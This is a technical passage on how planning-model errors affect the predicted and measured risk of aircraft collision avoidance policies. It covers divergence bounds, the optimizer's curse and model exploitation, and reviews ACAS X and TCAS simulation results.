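Kearns and Singh's proof already limits the relative change in a run's probability, but only for runs without a very unlikely transition. For the other runs, it makes an allowance for their total probability, which is small. This works for predicting average reward, but a good policy may collide only in runs that include a very unlikely transition, where the limit on relative change doesn't apply.

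### Averaging the likelihood ratio

A few runs may have a very large ratio even if most have a moderate one. Let L be the *likelihood ratio* of a run, its probability in the evaluation model divided by its probability in the planning model. (Importance sampling, a method for estimating rare probabilities, uses the same ratio.) If every run that is possible in the evaluation model is also possible in the planning model, the measured risk is the average over planning-model runs of L times an indicator that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, then gives for any α > 1

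p_E(π) ≤ (E_P[L^α])^(1/α) × p_P(π)^(1 − 1/α),

where E_P is the average over runs in the planning model. The first factor measures how different the models are, and the second depends only on the predicted risk.

With α = 2 and a predicted risk of 0.0001, the second factor is 0.01, so the limit is at least 100 times the prediction even if the models are identical. A larger α brings the second factor closer to the predicted risk, but makes the first factor depend more on the runs with the largest ratios. As α goes to infinity, the inequality becomes the limit based on the largest ratio.

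The inequality is often written with the *Rényi divergence*, defined here as

R_α = log E_P[L^α] / (α(α − 1)),

which makes the first factor e^((α − 1)R_α). Some authors leave out the α in the denominator. Atar and colleagues derived the inequality in 2013 from a more general formula. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, then worked out the best α for a given predicted probability.

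They also found that, even with the best α, the inequality gives no bound below 1 on the measured risk when the *relative entropy* of the evaluation model with respect to the planning model exceeds −log p_P(π). This relative entropy is the average of log L over runs in the evaluation model. For a predicted risk of 0.0001, the threshold is 9.2, or an average of 0.23 per step over 40 steps.

Dupuis and colleagues mainly studied sensitivity, the relative change in a rare event's probability for a small change in one of the model's parameters. A standard statistical inequality limits the sensitivity to about √F/√p, where p is the event's probability and F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameter affects the distribution of runs as a whole. For p = 0.0001 the bound is 100√F, usually far too high to be useful.

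The limit on how fast an event's probability p can rise grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Suppose that increasing the parameter raises the log-probability of any run at a rate of at most b per unit. One version of the limit is then b log(1/p) + √(2F log(1/p)), or 9.2b + 4.3√F for p = 0.0001. The same limit holds for every event that is at least this likely, so without simulating any collisions, engineers can use it to find parameters that hardly matter.

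### Outcomes that the planning model leaves out

If an event has zero probability in the planning model but can happen in the evaluation model, its likelihood ratio is infinite, so no relative limit on the change in collision probability is possible. The designer who planned for a fixed 5-second pilot delay predicted a risk of 0, but the measured risk was 0.335, which is not a multiple of 0.

The absolute limit still applies but is weak here. The only delay possible in both models is exactly 5 seconds, which has a probability of 0.067 in the random model. The distributions of delays are therefore 0.933 apart, so the collision probability could change by as much as 0.933.

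This problem does not arise in the other direction, when the designer plans for random delays and the pilot always takes 5 seconds. The largest likelihood ratio is then 1/0.067, or about 15. The 28-second lead has a predicted risk of 0.005, so the measured risk can be at most 0.075, and it is in fact 0. A planning model that includes too many possibilities may cause unnecessary alerts, but it lets the designer put a limit on the risk.

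This is a reason to give some probability to anything that might happen, as the ACAS X planning model does with pilot delays. But the amount matters too. If the planning model gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01, and each collision requires that outcome to happen exactly once, the collision probability can be ten times the predicted value. Assigning probabilities also doesn't help if the state has no variable for the outcome, for example if it leaves out the position of a third aircraft.

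### A margin of four standard deviations

Suppose a system plans to keep an aircraft 200 feet above the level at which it would collide, and in the planning model the error in predicted altitude is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 50 feet. A collision requires an error of more than four standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of 0.000032. If the true standard deviation is 62.5 feet, 25% larger than in the model, the same margin is only 3.2 standard deviations and the collision probability is 0.00069, about 22 times higher.

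The same 25% error matters more when the planned margin is wider:

| Planned margin, in standard deviations | Predicted risk | Risk if the true deviation is 25% larger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.055 | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0082 | 6 times |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00069 | 22 times |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.000032 | 110 times |

A wider margin still lowers the collision probability, whichever standard deviation is right. But the lower the predicted probability, the less reliable the estimate is.

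The total variation distance between the two normal distributions is 0.11, which would allow a risk about 3,400 times the predicted one for the four-deviation margin. The largest likelihood ratio gives no limit, because the ratio keeps growing further out in the tail. The Rényi limit is far tighter than 0.11. By Atar and colleagues' formula for normal distributions, the divergence is finite here for α below about 2.8. The best α is close to 2.67 and limits the risk to 0.0023, about three times the true value.

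A larger total variation distance can even come with a smaller increase in risk. If the standard deviation is right but the errors are shifted by 25 feet toward a collision, the distance is 0.20, nearly twice as large as before, but the risk rises by a factor of only about 7 instead of 22.

A mismatch confined to a few encounters can be worse than either. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 feet in 99% of encounters and 150 feet in the rest, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. The total variation distance from the planned distribution is less than 0.01. But the collision probability is 0.00094, about 30 times the prediction, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of encounters with the larger standard deviation. A sample of 100 encounters would contain one of these on average, and about two-thirds of the time its error would be under 150 feet, too small to stand out clearly.

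## Why choosing the best policy makes its predicted risk too low

The limits in the previous section apply to any policy. A planned policy is a special case because the planner chose it for its low predicted cost. The planner is more likely to choose a policy if the planning model underestimates its cost. The chosen policy's predicted cost therefore tends to be too low, even when the model doesn't underestimate costs in general.

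### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. If a policy's true cost is its cost in the evaluation model, the argument has four premises:

1. The planner predicts a cost for each policy and picks the policy with the lowest prediction.
2. Each prediction is the true cost plus an error.
3. For each policy taken by itself, the error averages zero.
4. The errors differ between policies by enough to change, at least sometimes, which policy wins.

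The chosen policy's predicted risk is therefore, on average, lower than its true risk. This average is over all the planning models the engineers might have ended up with, for instance if they had collected different data.

To prove it, write J(π) for the true cost of policy π and Ĵ(π) for the prediction. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the lowest prediction is no higher than the prediction for any particular policy. The same must hold on average, so

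E[min Ĵ(π)] ≤ min E[Ĵ(π)] = min J(π).

On average, the predicted risk of the chosen policy is no higher than the true risk of the best policy. The chosen policy's true risk can't be lower than the best policy's, so on average its true risk is at least as high as predicted.

Suppose ten policies alert equally often and each has a true collision probability of 0.001. Suppose also that their prediction errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.0002. The lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest predicted risk averages 0.001 − 1.54 × 0.0002 = 0.00069. The policy chosen for that prediction has a measured risk of 0.001, about 45% higher. The regret is zero because all ten policies are equally good.

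The effect grows with the number of candidates. With a thousand such policies, the chosen policy's predicted risk averages 0.00035. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. For rare events, a model is more likely to be wrong by some factor than by some fixed amount. If the logarithm of each prediction has a standard deviation of log 2, so that being off by a factor of two is normal, the chosen policy's predicted risk averages 0.0003 with only ten policies, although each prediction still averages 0.001.

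The effect is weaker when the candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated how far the winner falls short of its estimate on average, for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. Everything is in units of the standard deviation of the errors:

| Spacing between true values | Average shortfall | Probability of picking the best |
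|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original 2006 article gave a shortfall of only 0.22 at a spacing of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation. The prediction is least reliable when the candidate policies are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice does little harm.

One can correct for the curse by moving each prediction toward the average for policies of its kind. If the true risks of the ten policies vary around 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation, then on average half of any prediction's distance from 0.001 is due to error. The chosen policy's predicted risk averages 0.00056, and its true risk averages 0.00078, halfway between that prediction and 0.001. This correction requires knowing how much the true risks vary and how large the errors are, which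 is hard to know for collisions.

### Planning with a model estimated from data

A planner that uses dynamic programming chooses an action in every state, and the recursion carries each underestimate of risk back to earlier steps. This bias appears even with a single state. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two actions whose random rewards both average zero. If the planner estimates each action's average reward from n samples with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 0.56/√n instead of zero.

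They then measured the effect with a mail-order company's records of which customers were sent each catalogue. The data contained about 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers, sorted into 64 customer states. They estimated a planning model from part of the data, computed its best mailing policy, and evaluated that policy in a second model estimated from the rest. When the planning model was estimated from 1% of the data, it overestimated the policy's value by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum. This is a large error for a model with only 64 states and two actions, estimated from 1.6 million observations.

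For a policy that nobody had optimised, the upward bias nearly disappeared. The company's existing policy was worth $28.54 per customer according to the full data, and 250 estimates from small subsamples averaged $28.65. Individual estimates still varied, with a standard deviation of $0.97.

Evaluating the policy on fresh data removes the bias from the forecast but doesn't improve the policy. With 20% of the data used for planning, the forecast was too high by 1.6% of the optimal value (the prediction gap), and the policy fell short of the optimal value by 0.9% (the regret).

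Fresh data helps only if its errors are independent of the planner's. Mannor and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the form of the model produces the same error in both samples. The same would happen if the planning model and the simulator both assumed that pilots always comply.

### Where the premises fail

The third premise, that each policy's error averages zero, is the easiest to doubt. It can fail even if every transition probability in the model is right on average. In the grid example, a collision required two failed climbs, which had probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If engineers estimate the failure rate from 25 test climbs, the estimate averages 0.2 but its square averages 0.0464, because overestimates add more to the square than underestimates take away. The predicted risk for that fixed policy is then slightly too high on average. Mannor and colleagues show that biases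 of this kind shrink faster than the random error as data accumulates.

Engineers can also make the model pessimistic on purpose. If they add 0.0005 to the predicted risk of each of the ten equal policies, the chosen policy's predicted risk averages 0.00119, above the true risk of 0.001. Planning against the worst model in a set has a similar effect. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) note that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value. The predicted risk is therefore at or above the true risk, provided that the set contains the true model.

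An equal error in every prediction doesn't change how the policies rank, so the error in the chosen policy's predicted risk has two parts, one that all candidates share and one that comes from selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2021) make this distinction for decisions in general, where researchers had often attributed disappointing results to overoptimistic estimates alone.

Real policies share much of their error because they rely on the same model of pilots and aircraft. If the errors of the ten policies have a correlation of 0.9, the chosen policy's predicted risk averages 0.00090 instead of 0.00069. A planner that searches millions of policies doesn't produce absurd forecasts every time, because most of the policies are small variations on each other and their errors are nearly the same.

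The argument applies to the quantity the planner minimises, which is usually total cost and not collision probability. If a model predicts collisions correctly but is wrong about how often each policy alerts, choosing the best policy makes the predicted cost of alerts too low and leaves the predicted risk correct on average. The predicted risk is too low when errors about collisions affect which policy is chosen.

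### How planners find a model's errors

So far we have treated the errors as random and equally large for all policies. In a model learned from data, the errors are largest for actions that seldom appear in the data, and a planner tends to choose those actions when the model happens to underestimate their risk.

Suppose an aircraft has one well-tested escape manoeuvre that fails 5% of the time, and ten others that each fail 10% of the time but appear only ten times each in the data. Each of the ten has a 35% chance of having no recorded failures, and the chance that at least one of them has none is nearly 99%. In that case, the planner chooses a manoeuvre with a predicted risk of 0% and a measured risk of 10%. It rejects the better manoeuvre, which has been tested enough for its failures to appear in the data. The regret in collision probability is 5 percentage points.

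Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy is better than another in one model but worse in the other. It proves that almost any two different models are exploitable when policies can vary continuously, for example by choosing a climb with any probability between 0 and 1. The idea is to find a small change to a policy that helps in one model and hurts in the other, since the policies before and after the change are then such a pair. The only exceptions are models that give all policies the same ranking and models in which every policy is equally good. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

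The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner would encounter it. Two policies could swap ranks over a difference of one collision in a trillion. How much harm exploitation does in practice is an empirical question, and the recent evidence comes mainly from robots that train inside *world models*, neural networks that predict what will follow from an action, often as video.

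In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested published world models on actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran the altered sequences to confirm that they failed. On one set of tasks, a published model gave 79% of the 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, the study's threshold for predicting success. It did no better than chance at telling failures from successes. On a set of longer tasks, the same kind of model gave low values to nearly all sequences, including more than 99% of the successes.

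So the errors are neither independent nor centred on zero, but they aren't always optimistic either. All the models' predictions hardly depend on the action, which is bad for planning whether or not the errors are optimistic. Training on confirmed failures cut the 79% to 30% in one run and to 38% on average over four. It also raised the share of successful sequences that the model rated as failures from 31% to 38%. None of these failing sequences came from a planner searching for optimistic errors, so the study shows how many such errors exist, but not how many a planner would find.

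Policies trained in world models have had mixed results. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with a robot policy that had learned from one demonstration per task, and compared several ways of improving it with the same number of runs in the benchmark environment. An earlier method that trained the policy entirely inside a learned video model raised average success from 40.5% to 50.9%, more than direct training in the benchmark did, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. The paper's new method reached 35.8% on those tasks. It started many of the predicted runs near critical moments, so that errors had less time to build up, and it updated the video model with new data from the improved policy. It also used a better video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing exploitation.

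The update matters because the policy changes during training. The world model learns from the original policy's actions, and the further the new policy's actions are from those, the less the data helps predict what will happen.

More computing doesn't solve this problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean random noise in the reward leaves the direction of learning correct on average, and that the effect of the noise shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows. But a fixed error in the model is the same in every run, so more runs only help the learner find it. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing a world model with a policy that is actively optimising against it, because a model can predict ordinary behaviour well and still fail this test.

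Exploitation isn't inevitable in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between a planner's predicted and actual returns, though it compared them on only one task, a standard balancing task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The paper suggests that the returns were close because the planner looked only a short way ahead and because it replanned at every step, which let it correct for errors. It also notes that the learned model may be less accurate on other tasks.

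### Are simple planning models more robust?

*Policy Validation* gives a rule of thumb that simpler planning models often produce more robust policies, but it doesn't test this directly. The chapter's robustness experiment varies the evaluation model for one planned policy, so it doesn't compare simple planning models with complex ones. There are good arguments for and against the rule.

The optimizer's curse supports the recommendation. A detailed model has more parameters to estimate from the same data, and it adds candidate policies by letting the policy depend on more variables. Suppose engineers have records of 1,000 encounters in which 10% of pilots responded slowly. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.009. If they split the records into 20 types of encounter with 50 records each, the standard error for each type is 0.042, nearly half of the 10% they are estimating. Even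 if the type of encounter has no effect on how quickly pilots respond, the planner will *overfit* the records by delaying alerts for the types where pilots happened to respond quickly.

The type of model error may make a difference, however. In an earlier example, pilots took 2 or 8 seconds to respond depending on the geometry, and a system planned for the 5-second average collided half the time. *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models* (Ratner, 2022) describes a free-flying robot whose model left out a fan. The robot planned a path through the fan's air current, which blew it into an obstacle. Leaving out the fan made the model simpler but did not make the path robust.

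Whether to split the records by type depends on the amount of data and the size of the effect the simple model leaves out. Splitting is worth it if the share of slow pilots varies between types by much more than 0.04. If the share varies by much less, splitting mostly adds noise, at least until there is more data.

The textbook's advice to use a simple planning model should probably mean using one that has few variables but still allows for many outcomes, as the ACAS X model does with its spread of pilot delays. In the worked example, the fixed-delay and random-delay pilot models have one parameter each. Only the random-delay model produced a policy that was safe in both models, because it allowed for a wide range of delays.

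### Planning less far ahead

Stronger evidence supports another simplification, keeping the model but planning fewer steps ahead. Planners often do this by lowering the discount factor γ. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps and γ = 0.5 means about two.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a shorter planning horizon limits overfitting because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. The paper fixes the rewards and counts the policies that are optimal for at least one transition model. When the discount factor γ is 0, the only such policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, assuming no ties. The set of policies never shrinks as γ grows, and in a problem with 10 states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible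 policies.

They also prove a limit on the loss from planning with γ when the true discount factor is γ*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data contains n observations of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − q the loss is at most

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) √(log(2SAN/q) / 2n),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and N the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the price of short-sightedness and falls as γ rises. The second is the price of the model's errors. It rises with γ and falls with more data, so the best horizon should grow as data accumulates.

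The formula explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With 10 states, two actions, γ* = 0.99, n = 20 and q = 0.05, its value exceeds 99 for every γ, when the largest possible loss is 100. The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems of this size and estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs. The discount factor that gave the best policies averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. It rose with the amount of data. Since the best value isn't known in advance, they also tried choosing it by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and scoring the policy on the rest. This came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data.

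*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the worst case. Suppose the next-state distributions of two models are never more than δ apart. Then the models cannot rank two policies in opposite order, each by more than one unit of reward, if the effective horizon is at most 1 + 1/√δ. This limit is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so keeping the guarantee while planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

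Neither result transfers directly to collision avoidance. The random problems give a reward at every step, so looking two steps ahead is still useful. In an encounter between aircraft, nearly all the penalty comes at the end. A planner that looked only three seconds ahead would never alert in time for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond, however little data it had. With an accurate model, a shorter horizon can't improve the policy and may make it worse. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features of a problem that keep this loss small.

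A compromise is to vary the planning horizon with the state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much error the model accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where it accumulates less. In its experiments, this method learned policies more efficiently than the standard methods it was compared with. For aircraft, this would mean planning far ahead while both fly straight and relying less on the model once a pilot starts to manoeuvre. The safety of the early alert would still depend on what the model predicts for the manoeuvre.

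## What experiments on aircraft collision avoidance found

In 2010 and 2011, the MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers who developed the approach behind ACAS X measured many of these effects in simulation. They planned a policy in one model, tested it in others, and usually ran TCAS through the same encounters. TCAS is a useful baseline because its hand-written rules don't come from the planning model. If both systems do worse in a new test, the encounters are probably harder, but if only the optimised policy does worse, its planning model is the more likely cause.

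### Wrong values for acceleration and noise

The simplest mismatch is one wrong number, like the acceleration limit in the earlier example from *Policy Validation*. The policy planned for a limit of 1 m/s² did badly from some states at 0.25 m/s² and was slightly safer at 1.25 m/s² than at 1 m/s². The chapter also includes tests at other limits from 0 to 2 m/s². At 0 the aircraft can't change its vertical rate whatever the policy, so some of the extra risk at low limits is unavoidable. The chapter doesn't include a policy replanned for the weaker aircraft, so its results give the prediction gap but not the regret.

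An improvement as small as the one at 1.25 m/s² would be hard to detect by counting collisions. When the two models match, the chapter's 10,000 runs produce three collisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the collision probability runs from below zero to 0.00064, about twice the estimate. The chapter instead compares the limits using policy evaluation from each starting state, which involves no random sampling.

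In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) varied the noise in the aircraft's flight, measured as the standard deviation of their random vertical acceleration. The planning model is a larger version of the 2010 head-on model, with 8.7 million states, and the system can now also strengthen an advisory from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. The evaluation model has the same kind of vertical noise, but the aircraft also accelerate randomly in the horizontal direction and approach each other only roughly head-on. The researchers simulated a million encounters for each setting.

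One series of experiments kept the planning noise at 8 ft/s² and varied the evaluation noise from 0 to 15 ft/s². With no noise, every encounter would have ended in an NMAC if no advisory had been issued, and the policy prevented all of them by alerting in every encounter. NMACs appeared as the evaluation noise rose, and they became more of a problem once it exceeded 8 ft/s². The alert rate was lowest when the evaluation noise matched the planning noise. The policy outperformed TCAS across the whole range.

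This series mixes the effect of planning with the difficulty of the encounters, because noisier aircraft are harder to avoid whatever the policy. The other series keeps the evaluation noise at 8 ft/s² and varies the planning noise from 0 to 15 ft/s², so the encounters are equally hard for every policy and any difference comes from the planning. Policies planned for more noise alerted more often and had fewer NMACs, but the NMAC rate was already close to its minimum when the planning noise reached the true value. Overestimating the noise therefore mainly added alerts, while underestimating it made the policies somewhat less safe.

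The changes were mild compared with the earlier example of a fixed altitude margin, where a standard deviation 25% too small made collisions 22 times as likely as predicted. A likely reason is that the policy observes both aircraft again every second and can strengthen or reverse its advisory, so it doesn't depend on a single forecast.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also used policy evaluation to compute the NMAC probability from each of the 8.7 million states at different noise levels. This took eight seconds, while simulation at one minute per state would have taken 17 years. The dangerous region grew and its edges blurred as the noise increased. In the cross-sections they plotted, this happened gradually, and no states that had looked safe suddenly failed.

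### From a head-on model to radar-based encounters

Replacing the whole model is a harder test. In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the policy they had planned in their original head-on model with an alert penalty of 0.1. They simulated 500,000 encounters from an encounter model fitted to nine months of US radar data. In these encounters, the aircraft can turn and change speed, and the collision avoidance system receives imperfect measurements of range, bearing and altitude.

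| System | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00311 | 0 |
| Optimised policy | 0.000424 | 0.131 |
| TCAS | 0.000172 | 0.511 |

The policy removed 86% of the risk and TCAS removed 94%, but TCAS alerted almost four times as often. These are measured results, so we would also need the planning model's prediction for the same mix of encounters to calculate the prediction gap.

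With a penalty of 0.1 per alert, the average total penalty per encounter is 0.0135 with the optimised policy, 0.0513 with TCAS and 0.0031 with no system. By its own objective, the policy was therefore worse than never alerting, and its regret was at least 0.010. Each alert prevented only about 0.02 NMACs on average, one fifth of the reduction the planning model had to predict for an alert to be worthwhile.

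The mismatch in horizontal motion explains much of this. In the planning model, the horizontal gap always closes, so two aircraft at the same altitude are bound to collide. In the radar-based model, most aircraft pass at a safe distance, and only one encounter in 321 ends in an NMAC without any system. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledged that their policy alerted too often for this reason. The penalty for an alert, set at 0.1 of the penalty for an NMAC, was arbitrary. The policy beats having no system at any alert penalty below about 0.02, and TCAS beats the policy only if the alert penalty is below about 0.0007.

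Altimeter bias, a constant error in the altitude that an aircraft reports, roughly doubled the NMAC risk with either the policy or TCAS. Without the bias, the results from Kochenderfer and colleagues add up to an NMAC probability of 0.000192 for the policy and 0.000096 for TCAS. With no system, the bias raised the risk only from 0.00299 to 0.00311, because it turned about as many near misses into NMACs as NMACs into near misses. A working system leaves few aircraft inside the NMAC zone and more just outside it, so the bias causes more NMACs than it prevents.

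About a third of the policy's remaining risk came from NMACs that would not have happened without its advisories. In one simulated encounter, the intruder was climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute when the policy advised a descent to pass below it. The intruder then levelled off, and the descending aircraft flew into the NMAC zone. TCAS also advised a descent but later strengthened it, and the aircraft crossed safely. The 2010 policy couldn't strengthen its advisory because its planning model had no stronger advisory and the system kept its first advisory until the end of the encounter.

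The 2011 policy, which could strengthen and reverse advisories, did much better. In a million head-on encounters simulated with the model it was planned in, it had 3 NMACs and alerted 69% of the time, while TCAS had 169 NMACs and alerted 99% of the time. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then ran a million encounters from the radar-based model. With an alert penalty of 0.01, the policy had an NMAC probability of 0.000875, compared with 0.0113 for TCAS, and both systems alerted in about 93% of encounters. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy still had fewer NMACs than TCAS and alerted much less often.

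The ratio of 0.000875 to the 3 in a million from the head-on test does not measure the effect of model mismatch, because the starting positions, horizontal motion and planning noise also changed. TCAS itself was unchanged, but its rate rose from 169 to 11,300 NMACs per million encounters, so the second set of encounters was evidently far more dangerous. Danger can also vary widely between tests that use radar-based encounter models. In another such test in the same report, with perfect sensors, TCAS had only 154 NMACs per million.

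The NMAC rate of 0.000875 is also the lowest from a range of planning-noise settings. Its sampling error is only about 0.00003, so chance has little effect on the estimate. But a designer would have to choose the noise setting before knowing which one works best, and could easily get a worse result. A policy planned against three noise levels at once (covered in a later section) had an even lower rate.

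To improve the treatment of horizontal motion, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared two ways of judging how much time is left. The simple method divides the distance by the closing speed. The other computes a probability for each possible time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, including the chance that they never do. In a million roughly head-on encounters, the results were:

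| System | NMACs | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the simple time estimate | 1 | 939,745 |
| Policy with a distribution of times | 2 | 540,113 |
| TCAS | 101 | 994,640 |

The difference between one near mid-air collision (NMAC) and two is not statistically significant, so the simple estimate had no measurable safety benefit here. It did lead to 400,000 more alerts, a difference between the two planning methods that counting only NMACs would not have shown.

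### How pilots respond

The cleanest experiment changed only the pilots. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the same two researchers, planned three policies in 2011. One assumed a fixed response delay of 5 seconds, or 3 seconds for later advisories. The others used the two random pilot models described earlier, which differ in what a pilot does after the system changes its advisory. They tested each policy and TCAS with all three kinds of pilot, in half a million radar-based encounters. The table gives NMACs per 100,000 encounters:

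| Policy planned for | Fixed-delay pilots | Simpler random pilots | More detailed random pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Simpler random model | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| More detailed random model | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The policy planned for pilots with a fixed delay had 142% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with the simpler random pilots than with fixed-delay pilots, and 61% more with the detailed random pilots. The policy planned for the simpler random pilots had 18% fewer NMACs with fixed-delay pilots than with the pilots it was planned for, and 10% fewer with the detailed random pilots. The standard error of these estimates averages about 10%, so the two increases are much larger than chance would explain, but the decreases may be due to chance.

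With the simpler random pilots, the fixed-delay policy's rate rose 142%, from 5.8 to 14.0 per 100,000. The policy planned for those pilots had a rate of 7.2, so roughly 1.4 of the 8.2 increase was unavoidable even with the right pilot model. The other 6.8 came from planning for the wrong pilots.

The opposite mistake, planning for the simpler random delays when pilots had a fixed one, barely changed the NMAC rate, which was 5.9 instead of 5.8. It raised the alert rate from 11.5% to 12.9% of encounters, compared with 47.5% for TCAS. The asymmetry is the same as in the worked example with the 5-second and 28-second leads, but the effect is much smaller. The planning model in that example was deterministic, while this one included unpredictable motion by both aircraft, which was another reason to alert early.

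TCAS's NMAC rate rose by 138% and 82% with the two kinds of random pilot, evidently because its hand-written rules also project flight paths with a fixed pilot delay. The difference between the two random models mattered much less than the difference between random and fixed delays. With the detailed random pilots, policies planned for either random model performed about equally well.

A policy with fewer NMACs can still have a higher total penalty. With the simpler random pilots, the policy planned for them prevents 6.8 more NMACs per 100,000 encounters than the fixed-delay policy, but it alerts about 1,400 more times. The planner's penalty for an alert is 0.01, so the extra alerts count as much as 14 NMACs. The policy also strengthens fewer advisories, which offsets about 4 of those. The fixed-delay policy therefore has a slightly lower total penalty, even though it was planned for different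 pilots. One reason may be that the planner counted conflicts out to 1,000 feet while the test counted NMACs at 500 feet, so each alert looked more useful in planning than it was in the test. Most people would probably still prefer the policy with fewer NMACs, which implies a smaller penalty for alerts than the planner used.

The system also uses the pilot model from the planning stage during flight. It can't observe directly whether the pilot is responding, so it uses the model to infer this from the aircraft's vertical rate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that this inference can become unstable if real pilots behave in ways the model doesn't account for. Neither random model includes a pilot who flies against the current advisory from the start, as one crew did at Überlingen.

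### Sensor errors

The planning model treats the state as known exactly, but in flight the system has to estimate it. The 2011 prototype keeps a set of possible states with their probabilities and averages the planned costs over them before choosing an action. This accounts for present uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty disappears one second later. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to work well, because the choice of advisory hardly affects how much information the system gets about the state.

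They tested the prototype with perfect sensors and with errors typical of TCAS equipment. The standard deviation of the errors was 50 feet in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and the intruder's altitude was available only in steps of 25 feet. Pilots responded with a fixed delay. The table shows NMACs per million encounters, with alert rates in brackets:

| Encounters and system | Perfect sensors | TCAS sensors |
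|---|---|---|
| Roughly head-on, optimised policy | 1 (72%) | 29 (75%) |
| Roughly head-on, TCAS | 61 (99%) | 75 (99%) |
| Radar-based, optimised policy | 61 (12%) | 70 (20%) |
| Radar-based, TCAS | 154 (47%) | 143 (50%) |

Sensor errors clearly increased the number of NMACs in the head-on encounters, but one NMAC is too few to conclude that they made the policy 29 times as dangerous. In the radar-based encounters, the NMAC rate barely changed and the alert rate rose by nearly three quarters. The same kind of sensor error therefore mainly caused NMACs in one evaluation model and needless alerts in the other.

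Bearing errors explain the difference. The policy uses the bearing to judge whether the intruder will pass at a safe horizontal distance. In a head-on encounter, an inaccurate bearing can make a dangerous intruder seem to be heading elsewhere, so the system fails to alert. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the bearing error from 0 to 15 degrees, with 500,000 encounters for each setting, and found this sensitivity mainly in the head-on encounters.

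The version with the simple time estimate was much less sensitive because it uses only distance and closing speed. This supports the rule of thumb that simpler models are more robust, since a system can't be affected by errors in a measurement it doesn't use. In radar-based encounters with TCAS sensors, the simple version had 34 NMACs per million, about half as many as the other version, but it alerted in 39% of encounters, compared with 20% for the other version. Some of its robustness may come from alerting more often.

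The errors in these tests had no bias. Since altimeter bias doubled the NMAC risk in the 2010 test, the figures with TCAS sensors are probably too optimistic.

### When both aircraft carry the system

All the tests so far involved an intruder without a collision avoidance system. If the intruder has one, its pilot also manoeuvres, and a planning model that treats the intruder's movements as random noise is too pessimistic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared a policy planned with such a model to a joint policy, planned for two aircraft that both respond to advisories. In 500,000 radar-based encounters with perfect sensors, the two policies had similar NMAC rates, 7.0 and 7.7 per million. The pessimistic policy alerted in 25% of encounters and the joint policy in 17%.

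The pessimistic policy became safer when the aircraft exchanged messages and one of them had to choose an advisory compatible with the other's. The NMAC rate fell to 2.7 per million, compared with 12 for TCAS, and the alert rate stayed the same. These rates are so low that their exact ratios are uncertain.

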